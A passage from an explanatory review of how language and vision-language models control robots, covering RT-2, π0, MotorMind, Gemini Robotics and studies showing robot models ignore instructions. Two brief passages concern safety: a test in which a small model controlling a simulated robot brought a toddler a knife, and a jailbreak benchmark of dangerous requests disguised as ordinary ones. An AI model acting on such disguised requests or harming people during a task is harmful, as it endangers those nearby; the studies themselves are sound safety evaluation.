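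- **A new combination.** The agent had practised picking up one object and then going to another. When it had to pick up both, it scored 0.12, compared with 0.07 before training and 0.05 for random commands. But it hadn't mastered the practised version either, so this says little about its ability to combine what it had learned.
- **Synonyms.** When "go forward" became "move ahead" and the other commands changed in the same way, success fell by 87%, to 0.12. That was still better than the 0.01 the model scored before training.
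- **French.** With the goal, descriptions and commands all in French, it scored 0.02 on the simple task of going to an object. Random commands scored 0.30.

Random commands sometimes take an agent to the right object by accident. The trained agent probably did worse than random because it still strongly preferred commands that no longer suited the situation. Flan-T5 had learned enough French from text to translate simple sentences, but what it had learned from reward was tied to particular English phrases.

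SayCan's plans, by contrast, were almost as good for requests in French, Chinese or Spanish as for those in English. But only the requests changed language in that test, and SayCan's language model had no training in the kitchen that could be tied to English.

Learning from reward also took a lot of computation, because the language model had to process each possible command separately at every step. This limited Carta and colleagues to a small model and one simple environment.

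### General-purpose models controlling robots

By late 2026, engineers were directly connecting robots to general-purpose models that accept images. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an early example from September, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, it had made an impressive painting. In November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked general-purpose models first and second in its index of robot control, "ahead of any dedicated robot control architecture". It also noted that robots were still slow and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

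The meaning of such a result depends on the interface, the set of commands and tools that connects the model to the robot. Berman and colleagues compared three interfaces in July, using models that are now several versions old. A model could set the forces in the joints, write a program to control them, or give high-level commands to a network already trained to move the robot. The same model could look weak with one interface and strong with another.

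The models controlled a simulated arm by receiving images and sending small movements of the hand. They completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The researchers then gave them a cursor, a red mark they could move around the image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, the success rate of the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. The cursor did part of the symbol grounding by connecting an object's name to its position.

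Legged robots were harder to control. Real-time control would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could send only one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator while the model generated each command. Even then, no model could get a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model worked as a coding agent, controlling the robot by writing and running programs. For each of ten tasks, it had five practice attempts in different rooms. It then started afresh in ten new rooms with only the notes and code it had saved.

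GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got all the laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

The practice attempts let a model learn from consequences, as Carta and colleagues' agent did, but the model's weights stay the same and everything it learns goes into files that people can read. For example, if it finds out how hard to press a piano key, it can write that down.

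The models in this test had to do much more than SayCan's planner did. They had to find the piano keys in the image and write the code that pressed them. Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, only four months after Berman and colleagues found that models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained network to handle balance. The walking is weaker evidence of the models' own abilities, because they may have called a ready-made controller to keep the robot upright instead of writing that code themselves.

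Other recent systems still use a list of skills. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' *HomeBody* (2026), GPT Astra controls a real Unitree G1 by calling skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. Unlike in SayCan, the model sees camera images, is told whether each skill worked, and has a stored record of what the robot saw earlier. When someone said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", the system used stored images to find the medicine, which was out of view. The model works out what the person means and where the object is, and the skills supply the movements.

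A model can recognise an object without being able to handle it well. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports on a simulated test in which general-purpose models beat specialised robot networks at following instructions and judging positions, but did worse at opening doors and pouring. In one case, a model identified a pot but gripped it awkwardly. When prompted to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The prompt supplied an affordance that SayCan would have had to learn by trial and error.

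Models can also respond well to a situation described in text and badly to the same situation when they have to perceive it. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested Claude models on everyday scenarios, first in text and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this figure is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home.

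Progress has been fast on real robots too. According to another Chinese report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% over 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in that test.

### Measured movements in MotorMind

The clearest account of what a general-purpose model can supply by itself comes from a system called MotorMind. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MotorMind*, gave a vision-language model neither a list of skills nor a tool for finding objects. The model asks for movements such as "move forward by 12.20mm", a rotation by some angle, or opening and closing the gripper. Ordinary control software turns these into motion. The model had no training for the tasks, and it does several jobs in turn:

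1. It splits the request into smaller goals and writes a test of success for each. To carry a cube to a bowl, for example, the arm must reach the bowl with the cube still in the gripper.
2. It looks at the camera images and proposes a few movements.
3. While the arm moves, it checks new images in the background and can cancel the remaining movements if something looks wrong.
4. It decides whether the goal has been reached, using the images and the robot's own measurements, and then moves on, tries again or makes a new plan.

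SayCan estimated in advance whether a step would work, but MotorMind has no such estimate, so it tries the step and measures the result. In one run on a real arm, the robot was supposed to pick up a blue cube but moved towards a white bowl. The background check detected the mistake, and the model found the cube in a new image and finished the task.

Li and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small, fast model. They compared it with CaP-X, a recent system that writes robot code, as Code as Policies does, and can call tools that find objects.

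| System | Original tasks | Tasks with changed wording, objects, positions or goals |
|---|---|---|
| CaP-X, one attempt at the code | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| CaP-X, up to ten rounds | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| MotorMind | 66.7% | 53.8% |

CaP-X used larger models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5) than MotorMind did, so MotorMind's advantage probably comes from its interface and constant checking. Without the ability to replan, MotorMind's success rate on the original tasks fell from 66.7% to 36.7%. Using a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, raised it from 66.7% to 83.3%.

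On a real arm, MotorMind put a cube, a toy corn cob or a battery into a bowl or box in 95% of trials, including trials in which a person moved things during the task. When the request described the object instead of naming it, as in "the food item", the robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. In a simulated test of only five tasks, where the instruction changed partway through, MotorMind and CaP-X both succeeded 60% of the time.

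MotorMind's most common errors were failures of symbol grounding, such as choosing the wrong object or place. Another major cause of failure was declaring a task finished too early. These errors are more informative than SayCan's because MotorMind had no other network to link the words to the scene.

The system is also slow, averaging 223 seconds per task on the original set. Several models fine-tuned on robot data for those tasks needed about 6 seconds and succeeded at least 98% of the time. Using a stronger general-purpose model makes the delay worse. In a separate test with questions about what a robot should do next, GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of action 60% of the time and took 8.7 seconds per question, while Qwen chose it 36% of the time and took 0.28 seconds. A delay of 8.7 seconds per decision is acceptable for stacking bowls on a table, but too long for tasks that require quick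 reactions, such as catching a falling bowl.

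## Models trained to turn images and words into movements

General-purpose models like the one in MotorMind take seconds to choose a movement, partly because they have to reason through each one. Engineers can avoid much of this delay by further training a vision-language model on recordings of robots at work. The resulting vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the movement directly. Google introduced the name in 2023 with its RT-2 model, and most later robot models follow RT-2's basic design.

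### How RT-2 was built

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, describe a recipe that adds no new parts to the vision-language model:

1. **Start with a trained model.** They used Google's PaLI-X, with 5 or 55 billion parameters, and PaLM-E, with 12 billion. Both had learned from about a billion pairs of images and text, among other data.
2. **Record demonstrations.** Over 17 months, people remotely controlled 13 robots in office kitchens. They performed more than 130,000 tasks, according to the journalist Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Each recording has a short label made of a verb and one or more nouns, such as "pick" and "7up can". The labels cover seven skills, including picking things up, knocking them over and opening drawers.
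3. **Write each movement as text.** A movement consists of three changes in the hand's position, three changes in its angle and a setting for the gripper. The researchers cut the range of each into 256 equal bins and used the bin's number. An eighth number marks whether the task is over.
4. **Turn each moment into a question and answer.** The question contains the camera image and the words "what action should the robot take to", followed by the task. The answer is the string of eight numbers.
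5. **Train on robot and web data together.** The model learns to predict the next token in both. Robot data made up about half of the mix for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E.
6. **Restrict the output.** When the model controls a robot, the software lets it choose only tokens that stand for movements.

PaLI-X already had a separate token for each whole number up to 1,000. PaLM-E did not, so the researchers took its 256 rarest tokens and gave them new meanings. These tokens are a kind of invented code, but the researchers fixed its meaning in advance, so the model did not have to develop a shared code with a partner.

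### From a mug to a movement

Suppose a robot's hand is above a sink, and someone tells it to "pick up the red mug". RT-2 receives the sentence with the latest camera image and outputs

1 128 91 40 128 128 213 255

These numbers are invented, as are the ranges needed to decode them. Let each change in position run from −5 to +5 cm and each change in angle from −15° to +15°. Each position bin is then 10/256 cm wide, about 0.4 mm, and bin k stands for a movement of

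−5 + (k + 0.5) × 10/256 cm

| Number | What it controls | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the task is over | Continue |
| 128 | Forwards or backwards | 0.02 cm, almost none |
| 91 | Left or right | 1.4 cm to the right |
| 40 | Up or down | 3.4 cm down |
| 128, 128 | Tilt in two directions | 0.06° each, almost none |
| 213 | Turn of the wrist | 10° |
| 255 | Gripper | Fully open |

The arm makes this movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model produces another eight numbers. When the mug is between the fingers, the model changes the last number to close the gripper. With these ranges, reaching something 30 cm below takes at least six commands. The 55-billion-parameter model runs in a data centre and sends one to three commands a second, so six commands take two to six seconds.

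The bins let the model represent a choice between different movements. If half the demonstrations go round the left of a vase and half go round the right, the model can give each route a probability of 0.5 and pick one. A network that predicted a single average would steer into the vase. But training treats the bins as unrelated symbols. If the correct bin is 91, putting all the probability on 92 is penalised as heavily as putting it on 240, although the first error is less than half a millimetre.

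### Words the robots had not practised

Brohan and colleagues expect nouns, relations and visual concepts from the web to carry over to the robot, even when its own data never included them, but they do not expect new movements to carry over.

To test this, the researchers gave the robot instructions such as "push coke can on top of heart", which refers to a symbol absent from the robot data. They compared RT-2 with RT-1, an earlier network of 35 million parameters trained on the same demonstrations but not first on web data. The table shows their success rates.

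| Type of instruction | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) | RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols, such as a number or a heart | 16% | 36% | 82% |
| Reasoning, such as "move apple to cup with same color" | 16% | 43% | 46% |
| People, such as "person with glasses" | 20% | 43% | 53% |
| Average | 17% | 40% | 60% |

On tasks from the training data, all three systems succeeded between 91% and 93% of the time, so better motor control can't explain the gap. Size alone can't explain it either. A 5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on robot data had an average success rate of 9% on separate tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The same model averaged 42% when it was trained on web data first.

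Some individual results are less impressive than the averages. Lee describes the best-known example, in which the researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, later recalled this as the moment the team realised the approach could work. With five runs for each of the three celebrities, the larger RT-2 succeeded in 8 of 15 (53%). A robot that always took the can to a random photograph would do at least that well about 9% of the time. RT-2 did much better when told to move the can near "X", "3" or "Y", succeeding in 14 of 15 runs (93%).

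PaLM-E's results are also harder to interpret. Its original training included images from robots, with questions about how to plan a task, and some of these images may have resembled the test scenes. The training data did not include the robots' movements. PaLI-X's higher average on these instructions is therefore clearer evidence that knowledge from the web can guide a robot arm.

RT-2 could use new words to work out which object to act on, but it could only make movements the robot had practised. It was poor at picking things up by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In a test with a different robot that pushes objects around a table, the model went to the pen it had been told to push, but the pen rolled off the edge. So web training extended the model's symbol grounding much further for nouns than for verbs.

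These tests also leave open whether a robot will follow the words when a familiar scene suggests a different action.

The researchers also trained a version of RT-2 to write a short plan before the numbers. Given "I'm hungry", it wrote a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, then output the movement. Asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, it chose a rock. They reported no success rates for this version, so these examples only illustrate what such a model can do.

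### Keeping what the model learned from the web

Training a model on robot recordings can make it worse at what it learned before. To prevent this, Brohan and colleagues mixed web data into the training, and they compared the results with those from training on robot data alone.

| Model | Robot data only | Robot and web data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters | 42% | 44% |
| 55 billion parameters | 52% | 63% |

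These are averages over the tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The larger model did at least as well in every category when its training data still included web data. The smaller model's success with the easier unfamiliar objects rose from 24% to 60%, but it did worse with unfamiliar backgrounds. Since the researchers ran each instruction only one to five times, the changes in single categories may be partly due to chance.

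The problem became more serious when engineers gave the models a separate part for producing movements.

### Movements without tokens

RT-2 writes the eight numbers for each movement one after another. A robot with two arms may need 14 numbers for each movement, and smooth control may need 50 movements a second, which comes to 700 tokens a second. Physical Intelligence, which Lee says was founded by five roboticists who left Google, avoided writing the numbers one at a time in its 2024 model π0 (pi-zero).

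π0 combines a vision-language model of about 3 billion parameters, called the backbone, with a smaller network called the action expert. The action expert uses the backbone's internal states and outputs continuous numbers instead of bins. It produces 50 movements at once. The robot carries out some of them, the camera takes new images, and the network generates another batch.

The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. Let A be the list of numbers in a demonstrated batch of movements, and let ε be a list of random numbers of the same length. Training picks a mixing level τ between 0 and 1 and blends the two:

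A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives this blend, along with τ, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real movement, A − ε. The loss is the squared error

‖v(A_τ, τ, images, instruction) − (A − ε)‖²

where v is the network's prediction. To control a robot, the system starts with pure noise and moves a small distance in the predicted direction several times, typically ten.

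Suppose a movement is a single number, with noise of 0.8 and a correct value of −0.2. The direction is −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0. Ten steps, each a tenth of that, take the number from 0.8 through 0.7, 0.6 and so on to −0.2.

Flow matching can also pick one route around the vase. If going left is −1 and going right is +1, the starting noise determines which route the network produces, and a well-trained network rarely ends near 0. The output isn't divided into bins, which would limit its precision, and producing a new batch takes about ten passes through a small network instead of hundreds of tokens from a large one.

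### Knowledge insulation

The action expert starts with random weights, so its first predictions are poor. In ordinary training, the gradient from its errors flows back into the backbone. Early on, much of that gradient reflects the action expert's lack of training, but it still changes the layers that store what the backbone learned about words and images.

The robot data doesn't correct the damage, because it contains far fewer words than the web. If no demonstration involves a saxophone, the model can lose the link between "saxophone" and pictures of saxophones without making any errors in the movements it is trained to copy. The effect resembles language drift, but it comes from copying demonstrations rather than from reward.

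Freezing the backbone would fully protect its knowledge. However, training a model only to describe pictures does little to make it represent the details needed to control a gripper, such as the gripper's exact distance from a handle. The action expert would have to work with whatever the backbone already represents.

In 2025, researchers at Physical Intelligence published a remedy called knowledge insulation, which has three parts:

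- The gradient from the action expert stops before it reaches the backbone.
- The backbone learns about movement in another way, by predicting the demonstrated movements as tokens, much as RT-2 does.
- Training continues to include questions and captions about ordinary images.

While the robot is working, only the action expert generates movements, so the system is as fast as π0. The researchers reported that models trained this way learned faster and followed instructions better.

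The remedy is the opposite of what helped the agents in DIAL, which needed gradients from a partner's network to learn a code. Unlike those agents, a VLA's backbone already has language that it could lose.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

Large models understand more words and reason better, but they run more slowly. RT-2's 5-billion-parameter version produced about five commands a second, compared with one to three for the 55-billion-parameter version. At three commands a second, a cup that slips from a gripper can fall about 54 cm before the next command, compared with 2 mm at 50 commands a second.

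A network large enough to interpret an unusual request is often too slow to control a robot's hand, so many systems use two. A large vision-language model interprets the request and issues short commands, and a faster vision-language-action model (VLA) turns each command into movements.

In Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot (2025), for example, an upper model chooses commands for a version of π0 to carry out. If someone asks for a vegetarian sandwich, the upper model uses images of the table to choose a command such as "pick up a slice of bread". It chooses again about once a second, or sooner if the person speaks. If the robot is clearing a table and someone says that an item isn't rubbish, the upper model can change the command.

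Demonstrations usually come with short labels, not conversations, so the researchers had a vision-language model look at each labelled step and write what a person might have said to prompt it. They then trained the upper model on these invented requests.

Google DeepMind uses the same division. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes an upper model that plans tasks, estimates progress, and can use tools such as Google Search or call a VLA to carry out a step. The lower model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, does some reasoning before each action and shows it to people (Google DeepMind, 2025). Both levels therefore produce words that a person can inspect, though readable reasoning doesn't guarantee that the movement follows from it.

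The next version appeared in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. Told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", it walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. The upper model can direct tasks lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions. It can also direct different kinds of robot. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* mentions a four-legged Spot robot fetching a snack.

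A smaller VLA in the same family runs on the robot itself, without an internet connection. Engineers typically need fewer than 200 examples to adapt it to a new two-armed robot, compared with the 130,000 tasks used to train RT-2. A VLA may be able to handle a new noun without any additional robot data, but it needs some to control a new body.

Dividing the work between two models can lose information. If someone says, "Bring me the mug, but careful, it's hot," and the upper model sends "pick up the mug", the lower model never receives the warning. Unlike SayCan, which chose from a fixed list, the upper model can add "by the handle", but the lower model must have learned to do that, and RT-2 was poor at this. When such a robot fails, an experimenter must inspect the command to tell whether the upper model misinterpreted the person or the lower model misinterpreted the command.

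### Gemini Robotics 2.5 on a production line

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, a few months after version 2. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier models, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, gives results for individual tasks.

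| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

Some of these gains are well above 100%, so the company's range must describe averages over groups of tasks. Sweeping is similar to the tool use that RT-2 couldn't do in 2023, and the newer model still fails at it about half the time.

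The most demanding test took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes Apollo 2 robots taking loose metal brackets out of bins and sorting them into containers. Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, adds that the brackets had to be in the order the cars on the line needed them. The reasoning model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96% of the time.

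Google DeepMind calls this a proof of concept. It did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they worked or how fast the line was moving, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It is also unclear what counted as one success. If the 96% success rate is per bracket and errors are independent, all ten brackets in a container would be right only about two-thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). Abel points out that human workers make almost no mistakes at this job.

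The factory result is good evidence that a VLA can handle real, jumbled parts outside a laboratory, but weak evidence that it understands language. The robots did one job with one family of objects, so a system that had learned only that job could have succeeded without understanding any other sentence. Choosing the right bracket does require matching the planned order to the objects in the bin, but a part number would work as well as a word. RT-2's 2023 tests are still more direct evidence of how a robot handles words that are new to it, because they changed the instruction and measured whether the arm went to the right target.

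Part of the progress came from using general-purpose models to help train the robot model. Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulated trials and digital copies of workplaces for the robot model to practise in, and analysed its failures. Simulation can supply movements that nobody has demonstrated, which RT-2 did not get from web text and pictures.

The upper model is also where the system can refuse a request, because a movement model that receives only "pick up the bottle" has no information about why the person wants it. With the release, Google DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the earlier reasoning model. 凤凰网 notes that the 99.5% score belongs to Argon, not to Gemini Robotics 2.5.

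Only Google's robotics partners, including Apptronik, Agile Robots and Boston Dynamics, can use Gemini Robotics 2.5, so other researchers can't test how it responds to different instructions. They can run such tests on π0 and its successor π0.5, which was trained with knowledge insulation, because Physical Intelligence released the weights of both in 2025.

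## Whether robots use the words they are given

When researchers change the instruction given to π0 or π0.5, the arm often does the same thing as before. A robot can complete nearly every task on a standard test and still put the bowl on the plate when someone asks for it on the stove.

### One scene, one task

Suppose a robot learns from recordings made in two kitchens. The operator always moves a mug to the sink in the first kitchen and always opens a drawer in the second. Each recording comes with an instruction, but the image alone is enough to identify the task. A policy p(action | image) can therefore imitate the recordings as well as a policy p(action | image, words), and both will get the same score if the test pairs each kitchen with its original task. If someone in the first kitchen instead says "open the drawer", the policy that uses the words opens it, while the other still moves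 the mug to the sink.

When a policy chooses its movement from the scene alone and ignores the instruction, researchers call this a visual shortcut. To detect it, a tester has to change the words and keep the scene the same, much as Lowe and colleagues changed messages to find out whether agents responded to them.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, blame the problem on "low scene entropy". They measure how uncertain the task remains once the starting scene is known:

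H = Σₛ (Kₛ/K) log₂ Kₛ

Here Kₛ is the number of tasks that start from scene s, K is the total number of tasks, and every task has the same number of recordings. In the two kitchens each Kₛ is 1, so H is 0 bits. If the operators had recorded four tasks in each kitchen, H would be 2 bits, because it would take two yes-or-no questions to identify the task.

In LIBERO, the widely used test that LIBERO-PRO modifies, knowing the starting scene leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the task. Almost all of that comes from Goal, one of its four main suites, whose ten tasks share one scene (10/40 × log₂ 10 = 0.83). Guo and colleagues built a test with 75 tasks in only six starting scenes, which leaves 3.78 bits.

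More recordings of the same kind would not help. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LangForce* that an action can add no more information about the words than the image leaves uncertain. In the two kitchens the image leaves nothing about the words uncertain, so training gives the model no reason to connect words with movements.

### Taking the words away

Lian and colleagues trained one copy of a model with instructions and another with images alone. They tested both in simulation, on LIBERO and on 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa.

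| Tasks | With instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Without words, the model did badly only on Goal, where it scored about as well as if it had picked one of the ten tasks at random.

This is strong evidence that most of these tests don't require language, but it doesn't show that a model trained with instructions ignores them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly by giving trained models a blank instruction at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. So π0 relied heavily on having an instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT much less. Some of the drop may have occurred because a blank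 instruction is unlike anything in LIBERO's training data.

Replacing the instruction with meaningless text avoids that problem, because the model still receives some words. LIBERO-PRO includes such a test, and *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) reports that models produced identical movements when given nonsense. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) reports that paraphrasing the instructions on that benchmark did not reduce success. A robot that ignores its instructions will pass any paraphrase test, so passing is not evidence of understanding.

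### Asking for something else

A counterfactual instruction gives the robot a different task in an unchanged scene. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 of these tasks for LIBERO's scenes, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background in training. They recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the new instruction or the one from the scene's original task, and which of the two tasks the robot completed.

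| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the original object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The robots mostly kept doing what they had practised. When the researchers removed the original object from one group of scenes, the three models touched the requested object 64.4% of the time on average, up from 39.0%, and their success rate rose from 20% to 40%. In many of the failures, therefore, the robots could make the movement but went to the familiar object instead.

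Hou and Zhao tested which parts of an instruction robot models fail to follow. They kept LIBERO's scenes, changed one part of the instruction at a time, and checked in the simulator that each new task was possible. The model π0.5 succeeded 93.8% of the time on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% of the time on the 59 changed tasks.

| What changed | Example | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 29.3% |
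| The action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 31.7% |
| The description of where the object is | The bowl beside the plate instead of the one beside the ramekin | 11.0% |
| Where to put the object | On the stove instead of on the plate | 0% |

The last row covers 260 attempts at 13 tasks, and Hou and Zhao report that the arm never turned to the new destination. Success with a changed object ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks. They suspect the model did well when a new instruction resembled one from training.

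Guo and colleagues tested whether models learn the words properly when their training scenes make the words necessary. They fine-tuned nine models on their ambiguous scenes, then swapped the objects' positions, gave instructions that combined familiar words in new ways, or did both. Their intent score measures whether the arm goes for the right thing, even if it then fumbles.

| Model and type of instruction | As in training | Positions swapped | New combinations of words | Both |
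|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| π0, spatial relations | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| π0.5, colour, size and shape | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |

These models did use the words. π0.5's average intent score over all the tests was 55.7% with an instruction and 12.3% without one. But π0.5 seems to have learned whole sentences as labels for whole tasks, so it could not reliably take "red" from one sentence and apply it in another. The older agents in gSCAN had similar trouble with new combinations.

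Guo and colleagues also tried π0.5 on a real robot. It succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects. The two sets of instructions asked for different movements, so the new tasks may simply have been harder. The researchers note that Physical Intelligence reports better instruction following in π0.7, a newer model trained on more varied data, but they did not test it.

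### Words that trigger a movement

Some models use a word without linking it to anything in the picture. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task with two objects, one above the other. The models had practised reaching to both positions. The researchers then rearranged the objects to pair familiar instructions with new layouts, and measured how often the arm grasped the right object, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

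| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 (NVIDIA) | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Colour words clearly affected GR00T-N1.6, even though it appears to understand places but not colours, because its 5% score is much worse than guessing. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, and the arm still moved down for "red" when the researchers put the red object on top. Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object whatever the instruction, which gave it 95% for "red" because the red object was on top. π0.5 often stopped moving early. The researchers suggest that the word and the picture prompted opposite movements that cancelled out, but they did not test this.

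They found similar behavior on a real arm. After training on 100 demonstrations with fruit and a basket, π0.5 could put a lemon in the basket. When they moved the target somewhere new, the arm reached for places it had learned in training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six models in simulation to separate the two habits. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In a second, they kept the scene and asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went where the scene's original task would have taken them, whatever the new instruction. The two older π models, and π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

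If the milk was always on the left during training, a robot arm that has linked words to movements rather than objects will go left when it hears "milk". It would pass a test that only checks whether new words change its movement. To reveal the problem, the test has to move the milk.

### Grounding that loses out

Zhang and colleagues then looked inside the networks to see whether the models had lost track of the moved object. A transformer processes each piece of input by drawing on other pieces to varying degrees, which researchers call attention. In PaliGemma, the vision-language model underlying the π models, attention from the words "wine bottle" goes mostly to the part of the image that shows the bottle. When the researchers moved the bottle, this attention followed it in PaliGemma and π0.5, but not in π0. The models already differed in this way before any of them trained on LIBERO.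 π0.5's knowledge insulation may be part of the reason, although nobody has tested that here.

Even with π0.5, the arm usually went to the object's old location. The words of an instruction can affect the arm's movements by passing through the image part of the network to the action part, or by going directly to the action part. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted how often the arm reached for the moved object.

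| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Words to image to action | 0 of 200 |
| Words directly to action | 64 of 200 |

The model's few successes disappeared without the route through the image, so it was using what it had learned about where the named object was. The direct route worked against this by pulling the arm to the place where the object used to be. When the object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. Ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict because both routes lead the arm to the same spot.

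This is the clearest evidence that a robot can have symbol grounding and still not act on it, though it covers only one model and five tasks in a simulator. Blocking the direct route still left 136 failures, so the shortcut is only part of the explanation. In π0, neither change made the robot reach for the moved object, as one would expect if the model had lost track of it.

### Does the phrasing matter?

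Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how much rephrasing an instruction affects a robot's behavior. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 responded comparatively little to rephrasing. Watts and Cui found that π0.5 always succeeded when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

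Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching. They ran the model once with the original instruction and once with an altered one, such as "left" changed to "right". They then repeated the altered run with one layer's activations replaced by those from the original run. If this changes the error in the predicted movement a lot, that layer carries information that matters for the prediction. They also used attribution patching, which estimates the same effect more quickly. Reversed directions and empty instructions had strong effects, while synonyms, more general words and mentions of objects that weren't in the scene had weaker ones.

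The two studies measured different things.

| | Wulff and Cangelosi | Watts and Cui |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Error in the predicted movement at single moments of recorded demonstrations | Whether the simulated robot finished the task |
| Wordings | Averages over synonyms and other changes | Pairs found by searching for large differences |
| Tasks | LIBERO-10, a set of long tasks | Several LIBERO suites |

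Whether the robot completes the task probably matters most. A recorded demonstration always shows an arm doing the right thing, so each image suggests the next movement whatever the words are. When the robot controls itself, one early movement towards the wrong object changes every later image. A robot with a small average error on the demonstrations can therefore still fail the task completely.

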